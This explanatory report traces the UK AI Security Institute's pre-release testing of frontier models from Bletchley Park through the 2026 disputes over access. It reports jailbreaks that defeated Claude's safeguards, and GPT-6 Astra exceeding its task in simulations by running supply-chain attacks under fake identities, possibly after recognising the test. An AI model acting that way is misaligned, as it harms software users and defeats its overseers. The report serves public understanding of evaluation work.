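# The UK AI Security Institute and Government Testing of AI Models Before Release

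## What was agreed at Bletchley Park, and what the Institute was set up to do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests the most capable artificial intelligence models, often before their developers release them. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and now belongs to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page. No British law requires developers to hand over their models, so the Institute tests what companies agree to let it test. Their commitments date back to a handful of speeches and documents from 2023 that do not match one another.

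### Frontier models, evaluations and early testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Which models qualify changes as AI improves, and a frontier model of 2023 would be unremarkable now. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Institute's founding document, acknowledged that the term is disputed. It also allowed the Institute to examine systems built for a single task if they could do a great deal of harm.

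An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds so that the model refuses or blocks harmful requests. The simplest kind of evaluation resembles an exam. In one early exercise, described in the AI Safety Institute's first account of its methods (2024), researchers gave language models from 2021 to 2023 the same 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Other evaluations take more work. In red-teaming, specialists probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. In a human uplift study, researchers compare what people can do with the model's help and with existing tools such as a search engine. In an agent evaluation, they give the model tools and a long task and see how far it gets on its own.

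Testing a model before release gives the developer a chance to fix a safeguard or delay the release. Developers do not fully know what a new model can do when they finish training it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) notes that people often discover a model's capabilities and limitations only after millions have used it and other firms have built it into their products. Some releases are also irreversible. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies if someone later discovers a problem.

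Testing after release is still necessary because models change in use. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) gives several examples, including a developer connecting the model to web search and outsiders finding a new way around its safeguards.

### The June offer and the "own homework" argument

AI companies first promised the government access to their models five months before the summit. On 12 June 2023, Rishi Sunak (2023), then prime minister, announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The access was for the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new £100 million government team that later became the Institute.

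In the phrase "early or priority access", "early" suggests seeing a model before the public does, but "priority" could mean being served ahead of other customers for a model already on sale. A week after the speech, it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

Sunak set out his full case for a government tester on 26 October at the Royal Society in London, where he also announced the Institute (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. Even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and they had an incentive to build the best models fastest, so he argued that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He wanted the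 state to do the testing because only governments can properly judge threats to national security, and only states have the means and the authority to protect their citizens. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the technology secretary, Donelan (2023), added that companies' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and warned that national security tests could have legal consequences for a private body that ran them.

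The argument that AI companies should not mark their own homework supports testing by an outside examiner, which could be a university or a non-profit laboratory. The national security argument is needed to justify testing by the state. It is strongest for subjects like chemical weapons, where the examiner may need secret knowledge to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous. It gives little reason for the state to test whether a chatbot gives biased career advice, which the Institute also went on to do.

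Sunak also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand. Companies would no longer be the only judges of their models' safety, but they would still decide whether to submit them for outside testing. At the summit's closing press conference, however, he said that binding requirements "will likely be necessary" in the end, as reported in LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). Some participants were already asking for the arrangement to be put on a legal footing.

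### Two texts in two days

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. It produced two texts that people still confuse with each other.

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit. No companies signed it. The signatories agreed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that its developers bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They resolved to keep cooperating, but nobody promised to provide access to a model.

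The statement on testing came from a smaller meeting on the second day. It appears in *Safety Testing* (2023), which the UK government issued as chair. It names Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. The companies it names are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China is not on the list, and Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that its representatives did not take part in the second day's talks. When journalists asked Sunak why, he said that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, and that he had got what he wanted, a Chinese signature on the Declaration.

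Coverage soon confused the Bletchley Declaration with the separate agreement on testing. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* reported that 27 governments had agreed to test models before and after deployment. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, described a joint commitment by 28 governments and leading companies to test the safety of advanced models before release. Both figures refer to the governments that backed the Declaration, which contains no such commitment.

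### Who undertook to do what

The chair's statement contains only a weak commitment to joint testing, that governments and companies "have recognised the importance of" collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing, which means testing their own models. Governments recognise an increasing role in seeing that external evaluations happen, but for models "developed within their countries". That qualification matters a good deal for Britain, because eight of the ten companies were American. On a plain reading, the US government had the first responsibility for getting an OpenAI model tested, although under the text other governments are still responsible for protecting their own citizens.

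The tests "should" take place before and after deployment. Governments "plan", "depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing and to share results. Britain set itself the nearest thing to a deadline, which was to have an evaluations process ready for the models due in 2024. No company undertakes in the document to give a model to anyone. The document is only the host's account of what a meeting concluded, not a contract.

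Ministers used stronger words elsewhere. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), issued the same day, says countries and companies agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release. A week later, the technology minister told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (Scully, 2023) that participating companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models. He added that the UK had "welcomed commitments" from companies to work with the Institute to allow pre-deployment testing, meaning testing by an outsider before the company releases the model.

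Scully told Parliament that commitments existed, but he did not quote them or say which companies had made them, and they are not in the chair's statement. His wording is also loose. Someone other than the Institute could carry out an "independent" evaluation, a company could judge for itself what was "appropriate", and "the next iteration" covers only one generation of models.

Sunak's public description had none of these qualifiers. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" under which like-minded governments and AI companies would jointly test the safety of new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, called the agreement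 "historic".

The companies welcomed the Institute in warm but vague terms. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes statements from seven of their leaders, none of whom mentioned handing over an unreleased model. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward to working with the Institute, Dario Amodei of Anthropic to "partnering closely" with it, and Nick Clegg of Meta to helping develop workable benchmarks.

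The Institute's founding document, which the government published that same day, says that companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access and adds, "We will seek that these companies will also provide access for the Institute". The prime minister was announcing an agreement, but his officials were describing access for the Institute as something they still had to obtain.

### What the statement left out

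The chair's statement does not specify which models should be tested, how long before release testers should get them, or how deep their access should go. It also does not specify what happens if a company refuses or if a test reveals something alarming.

The government had already considered much of this. Six days earlier, *Emerging processes* had listed what outside evaluators need. They need enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and access to versions without safety measures, since a determined user may find a way to remove those measures. They should also be able to study every component of the system that the public will use, where possible, and to share their findings, within limits. But officials presented the list as options for companies and stressed that the government was not mandating any of it, and the summit text included none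 of these terms.

The omissions have practical consequences. The AI Security Institute later estimated that even a light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and that thorough testing with human experts can take several weeks. A company that gave the Institute access to its model three days before launch could truthfully say that it had allowed pre-deployment testing, even though the Institute would have learned little.

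When reports appeared in 2024 that developers were withholding models, people could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the companies had broken a promise, and each side could cite a government document. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, published by the Institute for Government, described an agreement "for developers to submit their models to testing". Anyone who relied on that description, or on Sunak's own, would see a breach whenever a company released a major model untested. A company could reply, citing the chair's statement, that it had recognised the importance of collaborating and had collaborated.

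The Institute's descriptions of the agreement were closer to the weaker text. In February 2024, then called the AI Safety Institute, it wrote that countries and companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating" on testing. That May it described an agreement "to collaborate on safety evaluations". Given the published wording, it is hard to argue that a company broke a specific written commitment. A fairer criticism is that the companies let a prime minister describe their promise in stronger terms than they had accepted, and took credit for it.

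### The Institute's job

The founding document, which Donelan presented to Parliament, gives the Institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions are running evaluations, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The Institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It will not designate any system as "safe", and it is not responsible for decisions to release one. The document's definition of an evaluation excludes pass/fail tests and conditions for deployment.

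In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute set out in its own name how it would work, and repeated those limits. It had about two dozen researchers by then. They would test for four things:

- **Misuse:** whether a model makes it meaningfully easier to cause serious harm, with chemical, biological and cyber capabilities first in line.
- **Societal impacts:** how models affect the people who use them. In one early test, a model recommended diplomacy as a career to a teenager with affluent parents 93% of the time, and to one with less affluent parents and the same interests 13% of the time.
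- **Autonomous systems:** whether a model acting on its own could copy itself online, deceive people or build more capable models.
- **Safeguards:** how easily a user can get past them. In work with the company Faculty AI, basic prompting broke them at once, and more elaborate methods took a couple of hours.

The Institute could not test every model, so it chose which to test by estimating their risk. It based these estimates partly on how much computing power was used to train a model and how widely the developer was likely to make it available, which it admitted were rough proxies. The Institute would give developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy, and developers would still decide whether to release their models. It described its role as a "secondary check".

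The Institute refused to certify models for a scientific reason as well as a legal one. Testers can show that a model is capable of something dangerous by getting it to do it once, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a better prompt or better tools might have drawn it out. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute still judged the science "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification.

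The AI Safety Institute's approach to publication is harder to reconcile with its founding document, in which ministers promised "publicly accountable evaluations". The Institute kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and it aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive material. Both precautions are reasonable, but when the Institute publishes nothing about a new model, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested the model and found little, found something it could not disclose, or never received the model.

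## 2024: disputed access and the joint tests with the United States

In the spring of 2024, Politico reported that the Institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinised the Institute's parent department, responded on 28 May in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). It called the reported difficulties, "if accurate, a major concern", and warned that releasing models without the promised assessment would undermine the Institute's mission. The committee did not establish whether the reports were true.

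Instead, the committee asked the government to state publicly which models the Institute had tested before release, what it found, and whether developers had changed anything as a result or declined to. It also asked for a list of the models the Institute could not get, with reasons, and for the name of any developer that had refused access, with its justification. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quotes the request in full. Computer Weekly asked the department whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide, and got no reply.

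The committee's report referred cautiously to a "reported agreement" at Bletchley. The committee was less cautious in its press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, where its chair, Greg Clark, said the summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to the Institute. No company had promised to do so in the summit's written statement, but a list of refusals would still have been useful because it would have shown the public how well a voluntary system was working.

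### Reasons for delay, and doubts about the reports

The developers' explanations were mostly practical. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to satisfying a different tester in every country, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American government's AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The summit statement's emphasis on home governments gave some support to his objection to the British government as the tester. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked the idea of testing before release but said it was very difficult to implement, which was a problem that the developers and the British government could work on.

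Some people thought the reports were wrong. A commenter on an internet forum claimed to have heard privately, from unnamed people at the Institute and at one of the companies, that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models early. Nobody can check this claim.

The public evidence points to partial access. In February 2024 UK AISI announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing, but it did not name a model. The first results it published, in May, came from models that were already public, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The evidence of early access is clearer for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June. Its documentation, quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, states that the Institute tested a near-final version before release and shared the results with US AISI. The post suggests that the access was shallow, reasoning that Anthropic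 would have mentioned anything deeper. That inference rests only on what Anthropic did not say, but it raises a fair question about how much a tester can learn from a model whose safeguards it cannot switch off.

After a general election and a change of government, the committee published the ministers' answer on 10 January 2025 as its *1st Special Report* (2025). Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the government planned to put the Institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its lead role in voluntary work with developers. Ministers answered the request for details by saying that the Institute was working with multiple developers, but that much of the work was commercially sensitive and could not be published. Whittaker does not mention ministers naming any developer as refusing access. By then, however, the Institute had published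 results for two models that it had tested with the United States before their release.

### The agreement with the United States

The Institute announced its partnership with US AISI on 2 April 2024. The two bodies agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. Shared access mattered most to Britain because at least one American developer preferred to deal with the US government.

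The "joint" testing consisted of two sets of tests on the same model. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the two teams ran "separate but complementary tests". US AISI mostly used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that other researchers can also run. The Institute used many privately developed tasks, which are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data.

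The teams shared tools and methods. US AISI ran its cyber and machine learning tests on Inspect, the Institute's open-source testing software. Two of the four attacks it used to try to break Claude's safeguards came from the Institute, one developed privately and the other adapted from a public method. For the o1 test, US AISI also brought in specialists few private testers could call on, from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

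### What the Institute wanted from developers

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute described what it needed to test a model well. Some of this, such as fine-tuning and access without safeguards, was already on the list the government had published before the summit. The Institute asked for a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version the public would get. Without the "helpful only" version, a tester may mistake a model's refusal for inability. The Institute also wanted to talk regularly with the developer's own evaluators about their results and how to get the best performance from the model.

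Time was the other difficulty. The Institute planned to start with quick automated tests and follow with slower work by human experts if the first results were surprising or worrying, but a short testing window could leave no time for that work. To save time, staff wrote their methods and draft reports before they received a model. They were also considering doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model, though nobody had worked out how similar it would have to be to the released one.

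To protect developers' interests, the Institute limited access to small groups of staff and used code names for companies and for each exercise. In return, it wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests. It was still working out how much to tell developers about its methods.

### How the two joint tests worked

The two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024 and OpenAI's o1 soon afterwards. Both reports give the length of access only as "a limited period" before release. The teams first tried their tests on a separate set of practice tasks, fixed faults in the prompts and software, and then ran the full set.

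In many of the tests the model worked as an agent. The testing software gave it a task and a list of tools, then ran each command the model proposed and returned the result, until the model finished or ran out of steps. Most of the cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a simulated computer system. The cyber scores below use Pass@10, which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The other scores are averages over attempts.

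| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber tasks (40) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber tasks, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US machine learning tasks | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

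These scores are now out of date. Epoch AI's *o1* page ranks the model 124th of 248, down from first of 86 at its release. In spring 2026, UK AISI reported that a second model had completed one of the institute's multi-step cyber-attack simulations.

Both reports warn readers not to take the results as an indication that a model is safe or appropriate for release. They add that the teams spent far less on each task than it would cost to hire a human expert, so a user with more time and money might get better results from the model.

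### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024 and acknowledged the joint testing in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. The institutes gave the company their initial findings before the release. Four weeks after the release, they published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They compared the model with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test used all three.

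**Biology.** US AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. The model did worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, scientific figures and cloning (assembling pieces of DNA). It matched them on reading tables and slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it had software tools. The questions did not cover biological weapons. The Institute did its own biology work but published none of it.

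The Institute set 47 cyber challenges, 32 of them private, and graded them by the skill they required. "Technical non-expert" meant someone with technical skills but little security knowledge, such as a software engineer, and "apprentice" meant one to three years of professional experience. The model solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks and 36% of the 14 apprentice tasks. No model solved any of the three tasks at higher levels. Staff then retried some of the failed tasks, giving the model hints. In one case they supplied the correct strategy and a skeleton of the code, and the model still could not write a working attack. This is better evidence of a limit in the model's ability than a failed automated run, which might only reflect a badly worded prompt.

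US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. The upgraded Claude did about as well on it as the best comparison models.

**Software and AI development.** US AISI tested Claude on nine tasks that involved improving a machine learning model, scoring the starting point as 0% and the best human result as 100%. Claude averaged 57%, but its lead over the June version was not statistically significant. The Institute used 14 families of tasks, more than half of them adapted from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The hardest tasks took human experts many hours. Claude's clearest gain was in general reasoning. The Institute admitted to problems with its data. For example, it may have counted some technical faults as failures by the model.

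**Safeguards.** These tests produced the most worrying results. The Institute had developed a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, for the June version of Claude, and it tried the same prompt unchanged on the upgraded model. On a public set of harmful requests, the model complied 77.8% of the time on a single attempt, and with 97.8% of the requests at least once in five attempts. A simpler attack on Claude working as an agent raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. US AISI tried four attacks, and with each, at least half of the answers scored four or five out of five for helpfulness. Without an attack, 98% of answers got the lowest score.

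The Institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. It added that other companies' models had the same weakness, and that the teams had tested only the defences built into the model, not a company's other measures against misuse. US AISI and UK AISI do not say whether Anthropic changed anything in response, which was one of the questions the MPs had asked in May.

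### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. Its safety report on the model, the *o1 System Card* (2024), mentioned the government tests but left out the results. The institutes published the results on 18 December in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and in a longer technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The tests covered cyber, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The institutes compared o1 with the upgraded Claude and the three earlier comparison models.

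The teams tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public version. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff adjusted their software to help it recover from errors, then made more changes and reran everything when problems remained. Even after these changes, o1 succeeded in only 24% of attempts on a set of tasks with deliberately unreliable tools, compared with 73% for the older o1-preview. The early version's faults are a more likely explanation than such a large drop in capability, and they may also have lowered its software engineering score. The institutes made no claims about how other versions of o1 would perform.

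In biology, o1 scored below human experts in four of the five LAB-Bench categories and about the same as them in the fifth, which covers tables. On the 33 cloning questions, it matched the experts when US AISI took its most common answer over 20 attempts. US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer choices. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had been getting some help from the choices. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379.

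The clearest advance was in cyber, where o1 solved every Cybench task that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them solved. On the Institute's own tasks, o1 did no better than the upgraded Claude. The published figures for the apprentice level are inconsistent. The technical report's summary gives both models 46%, while its detailed results and the web summary give o1 36%. The detailed results also list 13 tasks, and no whole number of successes out of 13 comes to 36%. The Institute said it had not had time to assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities.

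### How much a small gap means

On Cybench, the upgraded Claude solved 13 of 40 tasks (32.5%), one fewer than the best comparison model, which solved 14 (35%).

A different set of 40 tasks would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error, the usual measure of this uncertainty, is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a success rate *p* on *n* tasks. With *p* at 0.325 and *n* at 40, it is about 7.4 percentage points, or three tasks. The gap was only one task, and US AISI described it as smaller than the measurement error.

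US AISI's later results support this. The task-by-task figures from November imply that the June version of Claude solved 14 tasks and the upgraded version 13. When US AISI ran the same 40 tasks again for the o1 report, the two scores were swapped, although the models were nominally the same. The Institute's apprentice-level scores for Claude are just as uncertain, because 36% against 29% of 14 tasks is five tasks against four. The web summary gives the percentages without the number of tasks, so its readers could not have worked this out.

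The o1 result is firmer. o1 solved 18 Cybench tasks to the upgraded Claude's 14, including every task Claude solved. But o1 solved one of the three cryptography tasks that Claude missed in all ten attempts and another in only one, so a rerun could easily have narrowed the gap.

A small gap can still help someone decide whether to release a model. If a new model scores about the same as models already on sale, it is probably not much better at the skill tested, and withholding it would do little to keep that skill from attackers. But this holds only if the testers brought out the new model's full ability, and a small gap does not show that the existing models were safe.

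The total also doesn't show which tasks a model solved. These models solved only Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human team 75 minutes or less, while the hardest task in the set took almost 25 hours. A model that solved the hardest task instead of one of the easy ones would still score 32.5%, but releasing it would be much more worrying.

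## February 2025 to October 2026: a new name, and access lost and restored

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ministers had answered the Commons committee's questions about access five weeks earlier. The renaming did not settle those questions, and developers still chose which models to submit.

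### What the Institute gained and dropped

In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, UK ministers said the new name was meant to reflect "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on, for example, stopping abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The Institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre.

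The press release also dropped a subject. The Institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Ministers gave protection and economic growth as the reasons for all this. Kyle called keeping citizens safe the main job of any government. In Munich he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but also argued that Britain could not have the growth he hoped for without managing AI's risks (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). On this view, people who trust AI will use it more, and a government tester helps to earn that trust.

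The same press release announced a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Institute tests. The government's new Sovereign AI unit, rather than the Institute, negotiated it. The government and Anthropic agreed to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research, and ministers said they wanted similar deals with other leading companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies and promised to keep working with the Institute on evaluations.

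There is no public evidence that the partnership softened any test, though a government that hopes to use a company's products has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. The partnership also didn't guarantee access, as Anthropic showed nineteen months later.

### How much of the work changed

Kyle said the work "won't change". Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". The same day, Kyle (2025) repeated the examples of weapons, cyber-attacks and crime in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee.

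Critics saw the announcement as a retreat from addressing harms that AI systems already do to ordinary people. But Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security" and that it had built a team to evaluate serious risks to the public.

The critics were right that the Institute's stated focus had narrowed. In February 2024 it had listed societal impacts among its areas of testing, and its career-advice test looked for bias. That account gave readers no reason to think bias was outside its priorities.

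But Hogarth described more accurately where most of the effort went. The same account put misuse first, and the published results of the two joint tests with the United States included no test for bias.

The Institute's work continued along similar lines after February 2025. The AI Security Institute's later description of its own work lists testing leading systems before their public release first, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through such tests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the Institute counted more than 30 models tested in two years, or more than one a month. This count is good evidence of steady activity, and is far higher than the public could have guessed from the few results published under a model's name. But because the two years include about fifteen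 months under the old name and ten under the new one, the count is weak evidence about the effect of the renaming. It also doesn't show how many of the models the Institute received before release.

Every example in the announcement of the new name involved a human wrongdoer using AI as a tool. By 2026, some of the Institute's most prominent research was about models that misbehave without anyone asking them to, which fits the new name rather badly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it a priority to know whether other software can catch a model misbehaving. It also states that "alignment is not solved", meaning that developers can't yet guarantee that a model will behave as they intend. This research continues the work on autonomous systems that the Institute had announced in 2024. The Institute lost its work on bias and added a team on crime when it was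 renamed, but most of its research programme carried on.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "running commentary"

The Institute's access to models remained uneven after it was renamed. Google DeepMind shared Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model in the spring of 2025, with the Institute only after releasing it, and 60 parliamentarians protested this in August 2025.

The loose wording of 2023 had made this disagreement likely. Critics could accuse Google of breaking a promise, and Google could point out that the Institute had received the model.

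A late test can still lead to repairs, but it cannot give the developer a reason to postpone the launch.

Google DeepMind did share its next major model, Gemini 3, in advance. Whether the protest had anything to do with that is unknown.

In January 2026 ministers declined to give a "running commentary" on which models the Institute had tested. Confirming a test before launch would reveal that a product was coming, which is a decent argument for secrecy, but one that mostly stops applying once the model is on sale. Nearly two years after MPs had asked for a public list, people still relied on companies' own documents and on journalists to learn which models had been tested.

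### Mythos 5.1

Journalists discovered the next omission. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September 2026 without submitting it to the Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), which followed a Financial Times story, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the Institute.

Anthropic built Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity and the life sciences. It offered the model only to vetted customers, through one programme for defensive security work and another for biology, which it developed with the US government. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

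One could argue that Britain had less need to test a model that nobody in Britain could buy. I doubt that

 argument goes far, though. A cyber model can do damage in countries where it is not on sale, and Anthropic was already planning to offer it abroad.

The Cabinet Office responded by telling reporters that the Institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that reviewing frontier AI would be left to the US government alone. American officials had already restricted foreign access over the summer, when they banned exports of the previous generation of Mythos after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass its guardrails. They had later lifted the ban.

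### The White House request

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

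The American reason was that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). There is some sense in this, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American networks too, and each extra group with early access is another place from which the model or its findings could leak. But Britain would then start repairing its own networks later.

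A senior official put it more bluntly to Politico: "Because they're American companies". The claim to go first was not new, since the 2023 summit statement had already favoured home governments. The official added that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Outsiders could not easily check that, because the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

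Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which reported that the company appeared to have complied so far. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the Institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

No legal order requiring either company to comply was reported. But a developer that needs the American government's permission to export has good reason not to treat a White House request as optional, and Britain had no comparable leverage.

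### The report on GPT-6 Astra

Four days after Politico's story, the Institute published a detailed report on OpenAI's newest model. The dates point to a simpler explanation for the report than OpenAI ignoring the White House.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) states that the Institute tested the model before its public release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the same day, includes sections on the Institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily it can be monitored. The testing therefore came at least three weeks before the news of the request, although AISI published its own account after the news.

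Either American agencies had finished with GPT-6 Astra before the Institute's turn came, or the "policy with every new frontier model" was newer or less consistent than the official suggested, and the public evidence fits either explanation.

The report also gives an example of the early access the Institute had by 2026. OpenAI let the Institute test the model with its cyber classifiers (separate filters that block harmful activity) turned off, so that researchers could see what the model would attempt without them. The Institute had been asking developers for roughly this kind of access in 2024.

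Researchers asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was affected. In 29.2% of the tests, GPT-6 Astra went outside its task and carried out a full supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). In a typical run, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and used them to submit its code for human review.

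The researchers then took the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack and told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The Institute warned that some of the attacks may have happened because the model recognised that it was in a simulation.

The Institute was also restricting some of its own work in these weeks. It had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in July, in which AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people. It resumed most testing only around the start of October, after it had tightened controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A missing cyber result from September therefore does not prove that a company withheld a model.

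### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. American developers could again give the Institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

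Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the next day that the Institute would keep its access, and said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. The Telegraph credited his lobbying. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan gave some credit to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. The Telegraph also reported that the government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

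Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. He was more careful when asked whether the arrangement would last, and said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems right, because the White House had withdrawn an objection but the Institute had gained no new rights since August.

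Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted at least five weeks if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

### Which models the Institute saw

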